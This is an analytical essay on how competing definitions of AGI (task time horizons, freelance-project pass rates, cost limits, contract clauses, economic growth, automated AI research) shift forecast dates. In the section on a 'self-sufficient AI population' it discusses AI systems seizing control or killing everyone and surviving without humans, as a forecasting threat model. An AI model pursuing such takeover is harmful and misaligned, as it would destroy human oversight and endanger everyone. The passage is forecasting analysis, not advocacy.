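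### From clean tasks to messy work

Naam, a technology writer, calculated the 26.7 hours to argue that such numbers are misleading. The 80% horizon on real research work appears to be far shorter, with Naam's comparison implying about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of that gap exists because the companies' data cover models other than the one with the highest index score. When Naam matched the models, the METR-style horizons were still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

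A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam thinks the delay is longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would imply.

The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, so a single time horizon for "AI research" would average over very different abilities.

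A completion rate of 46% at two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two hours. That is ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes, compared with a ratio of 5.5 for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. The success rate on real work seems to fall more slowly as tasks get longer, but it starts lower because even short requests fail for reasons that have little to do with length. If one request in five were vague or impossible, no model could have a meaningful 80% horizon.

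*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme version of this pattern. The researchers had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 tasks, done wholly or partly in writing, from a US government list of what workers do. People with experience of each job then judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits. The models passed 60% of the time, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered the pass rate by only about seven percentage points.

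Time horizons stop being informative when success rates change this little with task length. The published formula for all the models together gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of about three seconds. Someone could use the same data to claim that AI can do two-week projects or that it can't reliably do anything.

Doubling times also become misleading when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, because a small improvement in reliability then greatly increases the task length that models can handle at a given success rate. Mertens and colleagues calculate that task length doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in any of METR's trends. Yet leading models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose only from about 60% to 70% between spring 2024 and summer 2025. The failure rate, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, is a better measure here. At 2.5 years per halving,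 models would reach 80% success on those tasks in early 2027, 90% in 2029 and 99% around 2037. For definitions that apply to ordinary office work, the required success rate may therefore matter far more than the required task length.

METR's original paper had already found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and follow-up work found that scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

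METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI kept improving exponentially on some abilities but was weaker where the work needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Similarly, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

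Reinforcement learning is a plausible explanation, since it works best when a program can check the answer immediately, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. It is uncertain how far skill on checkable tasks carries over to messy work. If it carries over well, messy work is a few doublings behind, and the dates in the table only need to be pushed back by a fixed amount. Otherwise, a definition that includes judgement could take many years longer to meet, however fast benchmark results improve.

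### Which horizon would replace a worker

METR says an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because most jobs are messy and METR's tasks cover a narrow range. Another reason is that the people it timed started each task without prior context, like a new employee or a freelancer. An engineer who already knew the software might need far less time. If that engineer were five times as fast, an eight-hour task in METR's collection would take them about an hour and a half. To match the engineer's full day of work, AI's time horizon would have to double another 2.3 times, which would take nine months if it doubled every four months.

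A time horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is probably longer than AI needs to do many jobs, because few people spend that long on one indivisible task. An accountant's year consists mostly of tasks that last hours or days. A system that could finish tasks that take a person a week might handle nearly all of them if it could keep good notes about each client. Its ability to replace the accountant would then depend more on its memory and reliability than on the length of the longest task it could finish.

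Nobody has measured what time horizon AI needs to automate coding. Forecasters who use horizons to predict when this will happen have to choose one, and Kokotajlo's reduction of the required horizon from three years to one, mentioned earlier, shows how loosely the evidence constrains the choice. Observing which jobs companies hand over to AI as horizons grow could settle the question, but by then the forecast would be of little use.

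### An AI population that needs nobody

The most demanding definition of autonomy does not include task length. At the start of 2026, Cotra proposed forecasting a "self-sufficient AI population". This means AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to use robots to repair the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, turn these into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods, they would need to find substitutes for scarce materials, guard against dangers such as solar storms and make new scientific discoveries. If they couldn't do one essential job, such as repairing chip-making machines, they would all eventually shut down. Individual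 AIs could still make mistakes as long as others noticed and fixed them, so the definition doesn't require anything like 99% success on each task.

Unlike METR's measure, this one depends on adoption. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, the AI population might not survive those people's deaths. Cotra considers this dependence on adoption an advantage. Cotra argues that AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own production as soon as they could, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would probably not delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with Cotra about the future, which vaguer phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" would hide.

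Cotra's other reason is a professional interest in whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so the milestone marks when AIs could kill everyone and survive. Waiting until then to start precautions would be unsafe, since AIs might seize control while they still relied on people for physical work.

Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The two milestones differ, because a self-sufficient population doesn't need surgeons or hairdressers, while HLMI doesn't require anyone to have built the factories. But mining, chip-making and original science are among the harder kinds of human work, so most of the gap must come from different views of how fast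 AI will progress. Cotra expects many people who say AGI has already arrived to find the ten-year forecast crazy.

The definition is vivid but hard to check. Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and a few people still do odd jobs along the supply chain. The only way to be sure how replaceable those people were would be to remove them.

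## Economic value: paid work, cost, revenue and growth

Some definitions of AGI are based on economic results rather than abilities, but they differ on which result matters. They may require an AI system to do work that people pay for, do it cheaply enough to be worth using, earn its developer a certain amount of money, or make the whole economy grow faster. These milestones could be years apart, though people often treat them as one.

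### Outperforming people at valuable work

OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, requires AGI to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean just over half or nearly all, and it could be measured by jobs, hours or wages. "Outperform" is stricter than "match". The wording doesn't exclude physical work.

In the Charter, OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Someone who reads "most" in the definition of AGI as half of all work would expect the promise to take effect earlier than someone who reads it as nearly all.

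*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that comes fairly close to the Charter's definition. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. Each includes the written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

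In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had a pass rate of 2.5% on the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a pass rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

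Astra, which Brockman launched with talk of an AGI era, fails on about four in five of the index's projects. If the index represents "economically valuable work", Astra falls well short of OpenAI's own definition of AGI. But the index is an imperfect measure of that work, and its omissions could make Astra's score too high or too low. It leaves out tutoring, project management and other work with people, which would probably be harder for AI. It also leaves out back-end programming, which AI does well but evaluators can't easily judge on the test's web platform.

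The score also depends on whether a definition counts projects completed or money earned. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of their value, because it succeeded on cheaper ones.

We can use the two results to see how much depends on the word "most". In October 2025 the best agent had one success for every 39 failures, and by November 2026 it had about seven successes for every ten failures. The ratio of successes to failures doubled about every 2.6 months. The table extrapolates from that rate.

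| Meaning of "most work" | Projects AI must do | Date on this trend |
|---|---|---|
| Half of remote work | 50% | December 2026 |
| Half of all work, if 40% is physical and AI can do none of that | 83% | June 2027 |
| Nine-tenths of remote work | 90% | August 2027 |
| Virtually all remote work | 99% | May 2028 |

A line through two points is weak evidence, and the last two rows have another problem, which is that even a second freelancer wouldn't always match the first one's work. If evaluators couldn't declare a tie, two equally good professionals would each win half the time. A score of 99% might therefore require AI that is much better than professionals, rather than AI that can do nearly all of their work.

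### Why whole projects score lower than tasks

AI did far better on a different test in 2025. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. The tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. Other experts compared AI and human deliverables for 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or equal to the human work in 47.6% of comparisons.

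In October 2025, someone could have used published tests to argue either that AI was close to doing half of valuable work or that it could do almost none of it.

Task length explains only part of the gap between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The average GDPval task takes an expert seven hours, about a quarter of the Remote Labor Index mean. If success fell with length as steeply as GPT-5's did on METR's software tasks, making GDPval tasks four times longer would cut the score to about 22%. With the much gentler slope that Mertens and colleagues found for office tasks, it would still be about 43%.

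The tasks also differ. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's as the kind many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Many of their own projects require an agent to look at or listen to what it has made. Agents in 2025 were bad at noticing and fixing their mistakes in buildings, games and websites, but did better on sound effects, logos, reports and charts. The evaluators of these projects also knew which deliverable was the professional's, whereas GDPval's graders were not supposed to know.

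A client may also reject a project with many parts because one of them is bad. Suppose a project has ten independent parts and AI gets each one right 69% of the time. It will complete only about 2.5% of projects. If its reliability on each part rises to 91.5%, it will complete 41%. On these made-up assumptions, the 16-fold rise in the index since 2025 requires reliability on each part to rise by only a third. Scores on tests of whole projects can therefore stay near zero for years while AI gets better at the parts, and then climb very quickly.

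Some of those improvements are simple. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its deliverables carefully and look at them as images, it stopped producing the stray black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs. Experts then preferred its work about five percentage points more often.

Neither test requires AI to find out what the client wants, which is a large part of many jobs. GDPval's prompts contain the full context, and models did worse when the researchers removed some of it. The freelancers' briefs also had to be complete. A definition that included conversations before the brief or revisions after delivery would be harder to meet than either score suggests.

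The difference between matching and outperforming people is large too. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, workers rated 60% of AI answers as good enough to use without edits and 50% as at least average for a human worker, but only 27% as better than that. Only the 27% would count under a strict reading of the Charter. If recent trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect leading models to produce usable answers to 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, and better-than-average ones to 78–91%. The stricter word matters less as models improve. (The study covered only tasks for which GPT-4 had predicted a time saving of at least 10%, so "most work" is a wider target than most of these tasks.)

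### How a cost limit moves the date

An AI system that costs $20,000 to run on a $200 job can do the work but has no commercial use. Definitions differ on how much a system may cost, with the expert panel's AGI allowed up to five times the cost of human labour and HLMI required to be cheaper than human workers.

The price of a fixed level of performance is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the fall at 13-fold a year. A $50,000 car whose price fell that quickly would cost $296 after two years. If an AI system costs c times as much as a person and the limit is L times, the wait is

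months = 12 × log(c/L) / log(13)

If a system costs 50 times as much as a person, its cost has to fall by a factor of ten to meet a limit of five times a person's cost, which takes about 11 months. The next table adds stricter limits and two other rates of price decline.

| Limit for a system now at 50 times human cost | Price falls 3-fold a year | 13-fold | 80-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times human cost | 25 months | 11 months | 6 months |
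| Equal to human cost | 43 months | 18 months | 11 months |
| One-tenth of human cost | 68 months | 29 months | 17 months |

At the 13-fold rate, prices would cover the difference between the panel's cost limit and HLMI's in only about seven and a half months. Cost limits affect forecasts much more when forecasters expect prices to fall slowly.

The 80-fold column is plausible. Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a PhD-level science exam in January 2025 at 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question, a price drop of more than 80-fold a year. Rates of decline clearly vary widely around the average.

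All of these waits assume that the system can already do the job well enough. If it can't, falling prices don't help until someone builds a better model, and the first model with a new ability is often expensive. The waits also assume that the trend carries over to paid work. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the figure, measured the trend on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. A month-long project involves many more steps, plus software, corrections and waiting. Finally, the waits assume that wages stay the same, but competition from AI might push wages down and make the limit harder to meet.

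Human checking is a bigger complication, because its cost won't fall 13-fold a year. Suppose a firm tries AI first, pays someone to check the result and has a person redo the failures. As a share of the cost of human work, the total is

AI cost + checking cost + failure rate

If a model succeeds on 47.6% of tasks and a person redoes the rest, the firm saves money only if AI and checking together cost less than 47.6% of the human price. GDPval's graders took over an hour for each comparison, on tasks that take about seven hours. If checking takes a seventh as long as the task, the firm can save at most a third of the human price, even if the AI is free. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed such arrangements and found that OpenAI's models could save experts time and money, though less than one would expect from the price of a model's output alone.

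Mazeika and colleagues combine ability and cost in a measure they call autoflation. For each project, they take the cheapest acceptable version, human or AI, and calculate the percentage by which the total cost falls. If ten projects cost $1,000 each and AI can do four of them for $50 each, the total falls from $10,000 to $6,200, so autoflation is 38%. If AI costs $5,000 for each of the four, autoflation is zero, although those projects would still meet the panel's cost limit. The measure excludes the cost of failed attempts and of identifying them, so it is best treated as an upper limit on savings.

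A cost limit should also state how fast the work must be done. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, but twice as much for a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast. The same model could therefore meet a cost limit at standard speed and exceed it in the faster mode.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

For several years, who could profit from OpenAI's technology depended on a definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording from 2019, when Microsoft first invested and OpenAI planned to license only some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The only public definition at the time was in OpenAI's Charter, and it was too vague for a contract worth billions.

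In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement also included wording much like the Charter's.

| Version | Test for AGI | What passing it would have changed |
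|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No detailed test made public | Microsoft's licence would not have covered the new technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel confirms it | Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, its share of revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods |
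| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

The profit test is less precise than it looks because "able to generate" is open to interpretation. OpenAI was making a loss and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. If it made $10 billion that year and doubled its profit every year after, its total profit would pass $100 billion in 2032. But OpenAI could have argued years earlier that it had a system able to earn that much, and Microsoft could have replied that nobody could know this until the system had earned the money.

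The test also depends on things that have little to do with AI's abilities. If a rival releases an equally good model and prices collapse, profits may never reach the threshold, however capable the models become. Falling prices make it easier to meet a cost limit but harder to reach an income threshold. If prices fall 13-fold, customers have to buy 13 times as much for revenue to stay level. A company could also earn $100 billion from a modestly capable assistant with a billion users.

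The leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft didn't seem fond of the concept of AGI a few months before their companies signed a deal that relied on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed claims to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

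Under that deal, which OpenAI (2025) announced in October, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. This made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The deal also lowered the stakes. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and its rights to the research methods would end in 2030 at the latest, even without a declaration. Until OpenAI declared AGI, any model that Microsoft built towards AGI with OpenAI's technology would be subject to a limit on computing power, set well above what leading systems then used.

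Having a panel settled who would judge, but not what standard it would apply. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition hadn't changed, but they didn't publish it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel would have looked at profits, work or something else, so they couldn't have confidently forecast its verdict.

OpenAI (2026) announced the present terms on 27 April. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take that phrase to mean the AGI clause is gone. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described the loss of exclusivity as a new revision in July, but the April terms already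 included it.

OpenAI was moving away from the concept of AGI elsewhere too. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that a new statement of principles from Altman, also from April, focuses less on a future AGI than the Charter did and more on present problems and power.

Then, in September 2026, Brockman closed the Astra briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Parekh, 2026, *‘Lots More Apples & Oranges’ in AI*). Under the October 2025 deal, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and put Microsoft's share of revenue at risk. By September 2026, a declaration had no effect on the contract, so OpenAI could call its model AGI without a legal fight or anyone having to check the claim.

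### Transformative AI and economic growth

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects as part of work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Researchers there then tried to forecast when such AI would arrive. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors".

Cotra used nature as a guide to how much computation it might take to train a transformative model. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the main forecasts, describes the method:

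1. Choose an anchor, such as the computation a human brain does over a lifetime or all the computation evolution did to produce that brain.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount needed, how quickly computing will get cheaper, and how much more developers will be willing to spend.
3. Work out the year when someone could afford the training run.
4. Repeat this for each anchor and combine the answers, with more weight on the more plausible anchors.

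The low end of the lifetime anchor is about 10²⁴ operations and the evolution anchor reaches 10⁵², a difference of about 93 doublings. If the computation that developers could afford doubled every year, after allowing for better algorithms, those two anchors would give dates about 93 years apart. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how the anchors are weighted. Cotra's combined forecast gave an 8% chance by 2030, a 47% chance by 2050 and a median of 2052.

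That date is a forecast of when a developer can afford to train the model, though it is often quoted as a forecast of an economic revolution. The definition is about the model's effect on the economy, but the calculation includes no time for firms to adopt the AI or for anyone to build factories.

Two years later, Cotra moved the median to 2040. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because Cotra had become more confident that scaling up existing methods would be enough and had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative. Part of the 12-year change therefore came from a change of definition, but the published medians alone can't show how much.

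Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in a report on "semi-informative priors". It starts from how long people have tried to build AI without success. If the chance of success in the first year of trying was f, and n years have passed without success, the chance in the next year is

1 / (1/f + n)

Suppose research began in 1956 and had failed for 64 years by 2020. The chance of success by 2036 is then 20% if f is one-half, as in the textbook version of this rule, and 4% if f is one in 300. Davidson combined results from many such choices, and from measures of effort other than years, to get a chance of 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. The median was therefore after 2100, at least half a century later than Cotra's.

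This method barely depends on how advanced AI is defined. It counts the same years without success against a machine that can do half of all jobs and one that can do every job, so a forecaster can reflect the difference only by giving the harder milestone a lower chance of being reached in the first year. The method is therefore useful as a check on overconfidence but poor at distinguishing between milestones.

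Davidson also studied growth directly, asking in a 2021 report whether AI could make world output grow by 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. He judged it plausible this century. Growth of 30% a year would double the economy in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

### Why growth comes later than ability

A growth threshold is hard to reach, even with very capable AI. Imagine an economy in which half the workers do cognitive work, half do physical work, and every product needs both in equal amounts. AI then takes over all the cognitive work at no cost. If every displaced worker moves to physical work, output doubles and then stops rising because there are no more workers to move. If this change takes ten years, it adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth. For growth to reach 30% a year, the whole change would have to happen in under three years, and growth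 would then fall back.

Sustained growth at 30% requires AI that can also build and run machines, mines and power stations, so a definition based on growth includes the physical work that most definitions of AGI leave out. People who expect explosive growth reply that AI good enough to do all research would soon design better robots and the factories to make them. Cotra doubts that regulation and physical bottlenecks would delay the automation of AI's own supply chain by more than a couple of years. If Cotra is right, the example's assumption that humans still do the physical work would be the first to fail.

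Adoption adds another delay, as it did when factories electrified. Patwardhan and colleagues cite this delay as a reason for testing AI's abilities directly instead of waiting for figures on use and output. One year of rapid growth could be a recovery from a recession, so economists would want several years of data before they agreed that the trend had changed.

In 2026, AI companies' revenue exceeded forecasts, but there were still no large effects on GDP or employment. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Even *AI 2027* put its leading company at $38 billion in September, while Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

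(This $100 billion has nothing to do with the one in the old contract. It is revenue rather than profit, it belongs to two companies, and "annualised" means recent sales scaled up to a full year. Parekh complains that AI companies don't even count revenue in the same way.)

The lack of a visible effect is less surprising given the size of the economy. The world produces well over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so $100 billion is less than a thousandth of it. Even if customers gained five dollars of extra output for every dollar they spent, the gain would be less than half a percent of world output, spread over several years, and economists would struggle to distinguish that from normal fluctuations. Adoption was also still low. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected.

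GDP figures from 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what AI can do. If few firms had reorganised their work around AI, the figures would look much the same whether the best models could complete 2.5% of freelance projects or 41%. They are evidence against forecasts of transformative AI for 2026 that defined it by economic growth.

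## Automating AI research: forecasts of a narrower milestone

Advanced AI would show up in growth figures only after firms around the world had put it to work. AI companies would use it earlier, on their own research. If it made that research much faster, AI might soon gain the abilities it still lacked, so some forecasters try to predict when AI research will be automated instead of when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, says in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it has basically abandoned the term AGI in its own work and defines more precise milestones instead.

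### From coding to superintelligence

The group's main milestones are below, in the order it generally expects them.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Replace its human researchers too, with research taste equal to the best of them |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
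| Superintelligence (ASI) | Lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Research taste means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. AC and SAR cover only work inside an AI company, so an AI could reach both milestones and still be bad at other work, such as law.

*AI 2027* used a different coding milestone, the superhuman coder. To qualify, an AI had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster, and were 30 times as numerous. That is nominally 900 times the labour, before counting the extra skill. An AC, working alone, only has to be as productive as today's human coders would be without AI. The AI Futures Project nevertheless calls the superhuman coder only "somewhat stronger" than an AC, presumably because a company could quickly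 copy and speed up software that can do every coding job. Anyone who compares an old date for the superhuman coder with a new date for AC will slightly underestimate how far the forecast has slipped.

The argument that automating coding leads to improvement in all of an AI's other abilities has three steps. An AC lets a company write the code for its experiments much faster, but the company then runs short of computing power, since every experiment still needs chips. Better research taste eases that shortage. The group's forecasters estimate that the best researchers get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher does, so better choices could substitute for four times as many chips. Once AI has better taste than any human, it can run the research by itself and improve all of its own abilities, including those unrelated to research.

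How fast that last step goes depends on how quickly AI gets better at research and how quickly the easy ideas run out. If the first doubling of research speed takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months when each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, but 13 years when each takes 1.2 times as long. The model behind *AI 2027* had a ratio of about 0.7. The December 2025 model, with the settings of its co-author Eli Lifland, had a median ratio of 1.2, though the ratio was below 1 in 38% of simulations. These ratios count only improvements in taste. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which makes its takeoffs faster.

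The model is much less detailed about how skill at AI research turns into skill at law or medicine. The group calls that part "very rough", although every forecast of TED-AI depends on it.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland have published medians for AC since the new model appeared.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
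| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In January, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. The gap between the two milestones was about one year for Kokotajlo and three for Lifland. In April, the AI Futures Project moved both TED-AI medians forward by about a year and a half, which left the gaps roughly unchanged.

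Lifland's gap between AC and TED-AI was three years, compared with about six in the model. Lifland put AC a year and a half later than the model did, to allow for mistakes in the model, and TED-AI a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and on the wider economy. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, corrected for the same omission by capping the time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations, on average. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations to allow for unknown delays.

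Before 2026, the forecasts had been getting later. With Lifland's settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than one version of the *AI 2027* model. The group attributes about two of those years to a smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had left out the increasing difficulty of software research. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, the need for computing power to run experiments added another, and new estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons, added the remaining year. The milestone stayed the same, and most of the five-year change came from a better model rather than from new evidence about AI.

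In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier, and all of them now expect even SAR, a later milestone than AC, in 2027. They did so mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with most of the acceleration due to AI.

### Dates attached to the wrong milestone

After the new model appeared, several newspapers reported that a leading expert had forecast a later date for humanity's possible destruction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the mistakes in this coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident about 2027. The Guardian and others compared 2027, previously the single most likely year, with the new model's result for median settings. They also presented Lifland's settings, the default on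 the model's website, as Kokotajlo's view.

These mistakes can change the reported delay by years. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, was 2028. In January 2026 it was December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. A reporter who used 2027 as the old date and Lifland's median of January 2035 as the new one, and attributed both to Kokotajlo, would get a delay of more than seven years.

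eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* calls 2027 a "central estimate", although Kokotajlo had said that the group's timelines were already longer than that at publication. It also gives a single revised outlook, with autonomous AI research in the early 2030s. At the time, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AC were more than two years apart.

Even the group's own records mix milestones. Its history of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts gives his median as about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 in November 2020, but these are for different milestones, so the 20-year gap is not simply a change of mind. The first is a rough conversion of a 40% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The second is for the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out, and which could come before AGI. An entry from 2023 is for the automation of 99% of fully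 remote jobs.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates six things people may be counting down to, including a given ability, an effect on the physical world, the point of no return and a visible AI takeover. But Mowshowitz describes both SAR and TED-AI as superintelligence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) keeps SAR separate but equates TED-AI with superintelligence when summarising the group's November forecast. The group itself places superintelligence well beyond both milestones.

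### Why today's uplift matters more than the bar

The simple model of coding uplift described near the start fits in one line. If (uplift − 1) doubles every d months, then

months until AC = d × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

The model subtracts one because an AI that makes no difference has an uplift of 1x. With Kokotajlo's August estimate of a five-month doubling time, the formula gives these waits:

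| Uplift in August 2026 | Months until 20x | Months until 32x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (low end of METR's study) | 44 | 48 |
| 1.2x (high end of METR's study) | 33 | 36 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 21 | 25 |
| 4x (survey of Anthropic staff) | 13 | 17 |

The choice of row (today's uplift) matters far more than the choice of column (the bar). The formula depends on the ratio between these two quantities after subtracting one from each, so the same proportional error in either result has an equally large effect. But the estimates of today's uplift vary much more. After the subtraction, they range from 0.04 to 3, a factor of 75, while the two estimates of the bar are 19 and 31, a factor of 1.6.

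The problem is worst for low uplifts. In this model, uplifts of 1.04x and 1.2x are a year apart because AI's contribution is five times larger at 1.2x, even though a study finding either one would seem to show that AI barely helps.

The doubling time of AI's contribution is easier to estimate than its level. If employees always reported three times the true contribution, the forecast date would be eight months too early, but the estimated doubling time would still be right. If the overstatement grew over time, the estimate would be too short. There is also little data to estimate it from. According to the AI Futures Project, reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Taken literally, they imply a doubling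 time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who felt that progress was slower.

### Three routes to the same date

AC doesn't correspond to any score that researchers can measure today, so the full model estimates how much effective compute an AC would need and then predicts when a company will have that much. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The group estimates the compute needed in three ways.

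| Starting point | What the forecasters extrapolate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The length of coding task that AI can complete | Nobody knows what length an AC needs |
| Uplift | How much AI speeds up a company's coders | Measurements of the current value disagree |
| Revenue | The leading AI company's annual sales | Sales also depend on prices and on how much computing power goes to customers |

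The main difficulty in forecasting from time horizons is choosing the threshold. In December 2025 Kokotajlo was unsure whether 80% success on month-long tasks would be enough or whether an AC would need to handle tasks of 100 years. The longer horizon is about 1,200 times the shorter one, or about ten doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the two thresholds would be reached nearly three and a half years apart, which is about twelve times the effect of moving the uplift threshold from 20x to 32x.

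The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. The group expects each doubling of the time horizon to come faster than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. When Kokotajlo assumed a steady exponential trend instead and changed nothing else, the forecast for AC moved five years later, to 2034. A steady trend with the faster doubling time of recent years gave 2030.

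The modellers enter the current uplift, its growth rate, and an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. The model then calculates when AI could do the whole range of tasks alone. The forecasters give this method the most weight.

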